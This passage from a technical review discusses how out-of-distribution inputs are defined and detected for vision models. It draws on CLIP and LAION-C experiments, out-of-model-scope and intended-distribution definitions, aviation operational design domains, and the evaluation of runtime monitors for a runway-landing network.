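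Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues didn't claim to have measured performance on a truly unfamiliar style. That would require removing every sketch from the training data, and they weren't sure whether tattoos, or small drawings on objects in photographs, should count as sketches.

### Removing a whole style

The 2024 experiment addressed this problem by classifying images by texture. An image counted as *natural* if it preserved fine texture, as photographs and high-quality computer graphics do, and as a *rendition* if its texture was flat or simplified. Collages, images that were mostly text, and other unclear cases counted as *ambiguous*.

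Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train style classifiers. They set the threshold for "natural" so high that 98% of the validation images classified as natural were natural. This discarded more than half of the natural images but still left 57 million. A second classifier, which thresholds a density ratio, selected 16 million renditions. The researchers also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

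They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| A random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them, although it did slightly better on natural images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so too little data probably isn't the cause.

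The figure of 17.8% may still be too high for a style that CLIP has never seen. In a separate set of LAION images, only 95% of the images the classifier accepted as natural were natural. At that rate, nearly 3 million of the 57 million "natural" images would be something else, including some renditions.

### Why the two results are compatible

The first experiment removed images close to particular test images, while the second removed a style wherever it appeared. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues ran their style classifiers on the training set left over from the first experiment and found that at least 6.4% of it, about 12 million images, were still renditions. That is about three quarters of the number they found in LAION before the removal.

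CLIP can therefore recognise a sketch without having seen a near-copy, as long as it has seen millions of other renditions, but it does much worse if it has seen hardly any. These findings are compatible, but the teams interpret them differently. The 2023 team credits CLIP with learning features that generalise, while the 2024 team says that training on web data creates only the "illusion" of OOD generalization. The second description is fair if OOD means a new style, but 17.8% accuracy is still far better than guessing among hundreds of classes.

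Suppose the dog sketch belongs to one of the test sets. It is as far outside the training set left over from the first experiment as it is outside ImageNet, if we judge by similarity to individual images. But that training set still contains millions of other renditions, so the sketch is inside it if we judge by style.

### Combining familiar styles with familiar classes

It is still unclear whether CLIP must train on sketches of dogs to recognize them, or whether photographs of dogs and sketches of other things are enough. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this with smaller training sets that they could control. They always included natural images of every class, then added different combinations of sketches and other styles, such as paintings and clip art. They always tested on sketches of the same group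 of classes.

| Images added to the natural images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes that weren't possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of the tested classes as well as others | 44.3% |

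Other styles helped a lot, even without any sketches. Surprisingly, adding sketches of other classes made the results slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assign any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches, which would cause wrong answers in the test. When the added sketches showed only things that weren't possible answers, this shortcut could no longer cause these errors, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

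The approach failed for "quickdraw" images, which are very simple line drawings. One model correctly classified 50.7% of them when it had seen the class in this style, but 1.7% when it had seen the class only in photographs and several other styles. Removing style names from the captions didn't help. The network seemed to process these drawings with fewer of the features and neurons that it used for other styles, which may explain why it couldn't apply what it had learned from those styles. An image can therefore be an unfamiliar combination of a familiar class and a familiar style.

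Kempf and colleagues suggest that combining familiar styles and classes could also explain the small loss in the 2023 experiment, where sketches of many other things remained in the training set. They say this needs further testing. Their own training sets had between about 500,000 and 10 million images, far fewer than LAION.

### Six distortions meant to be new

Because ImageNet-C was no longer a good test for web-trained models, Li, Klein and colleagues created LAION-C with six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. They applied each one at five strengths to ImageNet validation photographs and reduced the task to 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "fruit", so guessing gives about 6% accuracy. The table includes scores for ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet, and EVA, a large transformer with the highest average score.

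| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | ResNet-50 | EVA | GPT-4o | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching colour replace its tiles | 28.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent line segments replace the image | 18.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | Parts of the image and its colour channels shift sideways | 20.8% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 71.0% |
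| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker | 23.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping circles, stars and squares cover it | 21.2% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Small patches of other photographs cover it | 7.0% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| Average | | 19.9% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 47.0% |

The researchers supported their claim of novelty in three ways. They pointed to LAION images that resemble ImageNet-C's distortions. They showed that models did worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. They also used features from a CLIP model to calculate the Fréchet inception distance from LAION, which was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

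None of these checks shows that the distortions are absent from LAION. The first covers the old distortions, not the new ones. Photographic mosaics and "glitch art" are established styles, and the code for the glitched images drew on a public program for making such pictures. The second uses difficulty as a sign of novelty, but the researchers adjusted the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a particular transformer did no better than guessing. The third compares whole collections, so the distance could be large even if LAION contained thousands of similar images. The checks do support the weaker claim that LAION-C is less like LAION than ImageNet-C is.

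### Comparing models with people

Nineteen people classified the distorted images in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had another 2 seconds to answer. EVA clearly beat the average person on four of the six distortions, and its overall average was higher than the 55.2% reported for the best human observer. That figure appears to combine different people, since each participant saw only two distortions. GPT-4o scored slightly below 55.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%. Both models date from 2024, so their results don't show how today's multimodal models would do.

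The comparison provides less evidence about whether models recognise objects as people do. Some models still gave correct answers at the strongest level, where the stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li, Klein and colleagues think these models use what remains of the background. For example, a strip of water might be enough to identify a boat. The models' mistakes also overlapped only moderately with people's.

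### Whether a published benchmark can stay OOD

LAION-C is now on the web. Its makers ask others not to train on it except for analysis, but people who collect images automatically may not notice or follow this. An experiment in the LAION-C paper suggests how much exposure could matter. The researchers took a model already trained on LAION and ImageNet and trained it further on about 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. At the strongest level of vertical lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%.

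This was much more exposure than a few stray copies would give, and the training images had correct labels. ImageNet's few thousand renditions didn't make ImageNet classifiers good at sketches, so a small leak might make little difference. But a benchmark can also lose its value without anyone copying its images. Li, Klein and colleagues cite earlier work finding that some training methods improved results on ImageNet-C only because they used similar distortions.

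A fixed benchmark therefore may not stay unfamiliar to future models, even though it will almost certainly remain OOD under the literal definition. That definition is of little use to researchers who want to test a model on unfamiliar images, so they have to check the benchmark separately for each model. A model whose training data predates LAION-C can't have learned from its images, but the next version of the same model might have. Researchers could keep some distortions secret or invent new ones for each test, though a secret distortion may still resemble something already on the web.

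### When the training data are secret

These checks require access to the training data, or at least a good substitute such as LAION. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that most leading vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are either closed or release only their weights. Outsiders therefore can't count how many sketches the training data contains.

Lin and colleagues instead infer which images are OOD from how models behave. They took photographs of everyday and street scenes from existing datasets and used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each photograph matched the name of an object in it. They counted a photograph-name pair as OOD if its score was low or another object's name scored higher, and as "hard" if both models flagged it. They then asked newer models whether the photograph contained the object. Most models' accuracy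 was 20% to 30% lower on the hard pairs than on ordinary ones, and GPT-4o's was 26% lower.

This is good evidence that the hard pairs are difficult, but not that they are missing from the training data. A pedestrian who is tiny or half hidden behind a van can be hard to see even if the model has trained on millions of similar pictures. Some of the photographs came from COCO, a dataset that Lin and colleagues say such models often use. Asking some of the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy on the hard pairs by about 10% without any change to their training data.

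For models with public training data, Lin and colleagues report negligible overlap between that data and pairs selected by the same rules. This is also weak evidence, because new photographs rarely have close copies in any training set. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found near-copies in LAION-400M for only 0.14% of ImageNet's validation images, even though most of those validation images show ordinary things.

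Outsiders can sometimes tell that a model wasn't trained on an exact copy of an image. Its training data can't include a photograph taken after training ended, or an image with a newly invented random pattern. But these methods can't rule out similar images. High accuracy on sketches could come from training on sketches or from generalising well, and low accuracy could mean that the images are unfamiliar or just hard. With a closed model, it is reasonable to assume that the dog sketch's style is familiar, but nobody outside the company can measure how familiar.

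### Distortions and recent multimodal models

Models trained on web images can still be unreliable on some common distortions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families with 49 kinds of image change. On a test of general visual questions, severely reducing brightness lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, while mild "glass blur", which looks like a view through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. The most damaging changes resized or bent the image and lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

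Turning pictures upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 distortions that Saxena and colleagues tested at high strength, and inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points. Some of this loss may come from the answer key rather than the models. These changes can alter the correct answer when a question asks which object is higher or what colour a car is, but the researchers kept the original answers, so such cases aren't covariate shift.

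A model might still be useful if it could warn people that an image was damaged. *DistortBench* (2026) tested a related skill by asking 18 models to identify both the type and strength of a distortion. The best model was right 61.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 51.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. The task is also hard for people, who averaged 60.2%.

The effect of a familiar distortion also depends on the task. *THEMIS* (2026) reports that Gaussian blur reduced GPT-5's ability to locate copied regions in altered scientific images by over 23%. Blurred pictures are common on the web, so unfamiliarity probably isn't the main reason. Finding a copied region can depend on fine detail that the blur has removed, and more training on blurred images can't restore it. The blurred dog is easier to identify because a dog is often recognisable from its outline alone.

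## Defining the boundary by the model's errors or its intended use

A landing system has to locate the runway in a camera image on every approach, and someone has to decide whether to trust the result. Resemblance to the training data is only an indirect guide, because models get some unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong. Safety engineers therefore may also define the boundary without referring to the training distribution, by the inputs the model gets right or by the conditions in which people plan to use the model.

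### Inputs that the model gets right

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the *scope* of a model f as

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where X is the set of possible inputs and Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. An input is *out-of-model-scope* (OMS) if the model gets it wrong. A *runtime monitor* is a program that runs alongside the model and rejects answers that may be unsafe. Under this definition, the perfect monitor rejects every input outside D_f and accepts every input inside it.

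The scope is specific to one model, so retraining can change it. The misread dog is outside the scope, even if it comes from ImageNet's validation set. The blurred dog and the dog sketch can be inside one model's scope and outside another's. The unlisted animal is outside the scope of every classifier limited to the 1,000 classes, because none of those classes is correct. Like the class rule, the formula doesn't cover the grey square unless someone decides what its correct label is.

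To show why they prefer to define the boundary by the model's errors, Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in three steps. A ResNet-34 classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no obvious step at which the images become out-of-distribution, but the classifier's answers can generally be marked right or wrong. That is harder at the strongest setting, where the researchers ask whether one washed-out picture of a dog is still a dog.

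They also mention a version for sets of images, in which a set is OOD for a model if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user has fixed. The first brightened set is in-distribution with a threshold of 80% but OOD with a threshold of 85%. This version is precise, but it can't classify a single image.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues then measured how well OOD labels match a classifier's errors. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as in-distribution data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained test images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks. With two network designs, this gave 54 combinations. They knew where every image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

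In tests with new classes, the median share of errors the detector caught was below 93%, even though these classes should suit it best because the classifier is always wrong about them. All the errors it missed in those tests were on ordinary test images. The detector missed a larger share of errors on altered and attacked images, and it also rejected many of these images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

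These figures depend on what share of the test images are OOD. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of ordinary images. If half the incoming images show new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of all errors. If only 1% do, 10,000 images produce 100 errors on new classes and 495 on ordinary images, so the same detector catches 17%. A benchmark with as many OOD images as ordinary ones can therefore make OOD detection look much more useful for safety than it would be in a system that rarely receives images of new classes.

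Scoring monitors on OOD labels can also lead to choosing the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects images whose features fall outside them. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the model's errors, but it had no such lead when they scored the monitors on OOD labels.

The two definitions require different training data. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Those images are clearly in-distribution, but a monitor meant to detect errors shouldn't learn to accept them. When Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified training images, the share of errors that Outside-the-Box detected rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were justified barely changed.

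### Whether this only renames error detection

Researchers had scored monitors by the model's errors before, as Guérin and colleagues acknowledge, so it is unclear what the new name adds. Every model is reliable within its scope by definition, even a program that guesses at random among ten classes, whose scope contains about a tenth of the images. Checking whether a new image is in scope also requires the correct answer, and someone who already has the answer doesn't need the model. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition but call it "purely theoretical" for this reason.

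Guérin and colleagues reply that a runtime monitor is meant to catch the model's errors, and that OOD detection was only ever a substitute for this. Researchers need correct answers only when they evaluate a monitor, not while the system is running, and they already have labelled test sets for that.

This is a good argument about how to score monitors. But a safety claim still needs a distribution, because a monitor's test score, like a classifier's, predicts performance only on images like those in the test.

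### The intended distribution

Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, keep the idea of a distribution but replace the one that produced the training images. Their example is a classifier that separates sitting birds from flying birds. Its training pictures show birds sitting in trees and birds flying in the sky, but its users expect it to recognise a bird sitting on snow. The *intended distribution* D_I covers all the images that the classifier is likely to meet in the real world, so its support is larger than that of the training distribution. The intended set of inputs is

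X_I = {x ∈ X : D_I(x) > ε},

for some small positive ε. Images far from this set are OOD, such as a tree with no bird in it, or a picture too dark to label.

The formula is hard to take literally because probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than 1/ε images can have a probability above ε. If ε is one in a billion, the intended set would contain fewer than a billion images, but sensor noise alone can turn one view of a bird into far more files than that. In practice, Kaur and colleagues instead apply a threshold to the relevant part of the image. They train a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class or to the background, and average its confidence over the pixels it assigns to a class.

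The method helped with misleading backgrounds. One test used a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, with pictures of water or land without any bird. When set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the method rejected 99% of these pictures, while the best of five earlier detectors rejected 42%. Its segmentation network learns from a label for every pixel, so it had more information than a classifier that learns from one label per image.

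Kaur and colleagues also trained on nine classes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested on VizWiz, which contains photographs taken by visually impaired people. A ResNet-18 classifier scored 74% on COCO and 68% on clear VizWiz photographs of the same classes, so they count the clear photographs as in-distribution. They count the blurry, dark and obstructed ones as OOD because nobody could label them. Their detector separated these from COCO with an AUROC of 0.985.

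Researchers collected VizWiz to help build tools for people who can't see whether a photograph is in focus. Such tools will receive blurry pictures, so these are part of the intended use even though they may be impossible to classify. The intended distribution could therefore mean either all the pictures people will submit or only those the model should be able to classify.

Kaur and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the intended distribution, D_I, to within an error δ as the training set grows. The proof assumes that extracting the relevant parts of training images already gives a distribution within δ of D_I. Nobody can measure δ without a sample from D_I, so the theorem can't show that a particular training set is good enough.

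### Writing the conditions down first

An *operational design domain* (ODD) is a written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where developers usually build the description from driving scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes starting instead from the parameters that define the domain and the kinds of data a system can encounter in operation.

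The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies this idea in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (second issue, March 2024), which calls for two descriptions. An *operational domain* covers the whole system, and an operational design domain (ODD) covers the "AI/ML constituent", the package of hardware and software that contains the model. Both set requirements for the data, so engineers define the boundary first and then collect images to fit it, which reverses the usual order in machine learning.

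EASA says that under its guidance it will initially accept machine-learning components only below the highest levels of criticality. EASA (2026) reports that it published proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the guidance in June 2026. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the framework still gives developers limited help in turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the model.

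### The design domain of a landing system

Dario and colleagues work through the case of a network that finds the runway during landing. Their ODD has four conditions:

- The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centre line.
- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
- The whole runway is visible in the image.
- It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other bad weather.

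Six numbers define the approach cone.

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

At 3 nautical miles (about 5.6 km), these angles put the aircraft roughly 210 to 370 metres above the runway and at most 390 metres to either side. Satellite positioning and motion sensors can measure all six numbers without using the image. This is an advantage over the statistical definitions because an engineer can tell whether an approach is inside the cone before the camera takes a picture.

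The description leaves out the height of the sun, the colour of the tarmac, the surrounding land, camera noise and file compression, so two images can meet all four conditions and still differ in almost every pixel value. Even the written conditions can be hard to check. The images in this experiment came without weather data, so the ODD monitor tested only the cone and would accept a foggy approach that breaks the fourth condition.

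Another landing system's training data had an unusual feature that a list of weather conditions and angles would miss. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate a runway's four corners. About 64% of their images came from airports with parallel runways, and the images didn't show which runway the pilot wanted. The researchers therefore painted a small square in the top left corner of the image, coloured red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. They say that a finished system might pass on the pilot's choice in another way, but for this network, an unedited camera image of parallel runways is unlike the training data because it lacks the square.

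A list of permitted ranges also doesn't specify how often each condition occurs, so it doesn't determine an overall error rate. Suppose an ODD permits landings at midday and in low sun, and a network misses 1% of runways at midday and 20% in low sun. If a tenth of landings take place in low sun and the rest at midday, the network misses 2.9% of runways overall. If half take place in low sun, it misses 10.5%. Some versions of the ODD do include distributions for the data.

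### Inside the domain but unlike the training data

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the operational design domain (ODD) from the part of it that the model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Hodge and colleagues call all three cases out-of-distribution, although only the Chinese sign is outside the ODD. They add that a fully self-driving car would have the whole real world as its ODD, so the ODD could no longer limit a safety claim.

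The landing data contain the opposite mismatch, training images that fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues started with 12,212 training images, all generated with Google Earth Studio, and found that only 7,868 of them (64%) were inside the approach cone. They removed the others, which left images of only 27 runways.

| | Like the training images | Unlike the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A generated image of a familiar runway from inside the cone | A real photograph of a clear-day approach to an unfamiliar runway |
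| Outside the ODD | One of the 4,344 removed images, if the network had trained on them | A real photograph of a foggy approach at night |

The researchers left real photographs out of their tests because the network had been trained only on generated images. The written operational design domain (ODD) omits the distinction between real and generated images, even though it separates every training image from every image an aircraft's camera would take.

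Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, asks whether we should call a new combination of familiar features OOD even if the model handles it well. For example, a network may have trained on one runway at noon and at dusk, and on a second runway only at noon. The second runway at dusk is inside the ODD if the ODD lists both runways and both times. Under Guérin and colleagues' definition, it is in scope if the model's answer is correct.

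### Dividing the work between monitors

Dario and colleagues assign each of the three boundaries to a separate monitor and run the monitors in sequence. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and orientation. The OOD monitor checks whether four simple image properties (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) fall within their ranges in the training data. The OMS monitor works like Outside-the-Box, comparing the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training. They reserve the term "OOD" for monitors that use only the input and its accompanying data, so the confidence-based and feature-based detectors that most papers call OOD detectors count as OMS monitors.

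The test used 2,212 generated images of 79 new runways. An answer counted as correct only if the predicted box closely matched the true one, and the network got 20.2% of the images wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported shares.

| Monitor | Errors caught (share of all images) | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
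| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give about 20% in the last column, so the ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors on these images. Together the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. The error rate was 20.2% among all images and still 17.7% among those the monitors accepted. Three monitors that rejected images at random would also catch more errors together than any one of them alone, so the combined gain is weak evidence for Dario and colleagues' claim that the monitors complement each other. The researchers do conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

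The OOD monitor was more useful on images damaged by software, but not consistently. Mild random noise raised the network's error rate to 31.9%, and the monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, including nearly all those the network had got right. A medium level of "frosted blur" raised the error rate to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected only 19% of the images, the same as without damage. The blur probably leaves the four measured properties mostly within their usual ranges. The OMS monitor caught only 6% of the errors under heavy noise. The ODD monitor couldn't detect any of this damage, because the aircraft's recorded position hadn't changed.

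### Another test called "out-of-model-scope"

Valentin and colleagues identify three things in EASA's guidance that need monitoring: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. An ODD monitor covers the input. Engineers can monitor the output by checking whether the predicted corners fit the known shape of a runway, or whether several networks disagree. For the internal representation, Valentin and colleagues propose a monitor they also call "out-of-model-scope", but it doesn't test whether the model's answer is correct.

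Their network divides an image into 256 patches and computes 384 numbers for each. A separate program describes each patch as a weighted sum of at most eight patterns, or *atoms*, from a fixed list of 512. The training images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and Bing Maps. Atoms that are active about equally often in all four sources count as "content", such as runway edges, and the others count as "style", such as the colours of one satellite service. The monitor then computes the probability that an image is in scope as

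p = σ(b + Σ β_j a_j),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and a_j is 1 if atom j is active in a summary of the image and 0 otherwise. The constant b can't be positive and the weights β_j can't be negative. The monitor therefore rejects an image unless enough of the right atoms are active.

With 34 of the 512 atoms, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, and 78% of those atoms were content. But the out-of-scope images in this test were crops with all four runway corners outside the picture. The test shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in view, which is much easier than detecting whether the predicted corners are accurate. Valentin and colleagues say that errors of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. In half of the ordinary test images, all of which contained a runway, the average error was above 1.9 pixels. An image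 with a clear runway and badly placed corners could be in scope for this monitor and out of scope under Guérin and colleagues' definition.

The label "content" also has limits. A second network, without the first one's general pretraining, relied on content atoms almost as much (80% against 82%), but its average error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. Valentin and colleagues also warn that if all four sources show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies will count as content.

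### Adversarial inputs

If a model's scope is defined by its errors, a successful adversarial attack always puts the image outside that scope, because the model gets the image wrong. The image stays in scope if the attack fails, so the same perturbed image of a dog can be outside one model's scope and inside another's.

Whether the perturbed dog image belongs to the intended distribution, D_I, depends on how strictly we read the definition. The image still shows a dog, so its relevant content is intended. But a camera would almost never produce that exact pattern of pixel changes by chance, so the image's probability under D_I may be far below that of an ordinary photograph.

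An ODD written in terms of weather, position and runway type includes the attacked image, because the perturbation changes none of these. Engineers could add a condition that nobody has tampered with the camera or its data, but they would then need a way to check it. Physical attacks are harder to classify. If someone painted false lines on the tarmac, the landing system's ODD would not make clear whether the runway still had the required markings.

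Guérin and colleagues used adversarially attacked images as one kind of OOD data in their 2022 experiments. The 2026 landing study, which Guérin co-wrote, instead lists adversarial attacks as a source of in-distribution errors and leaves them to the OMS monitor.
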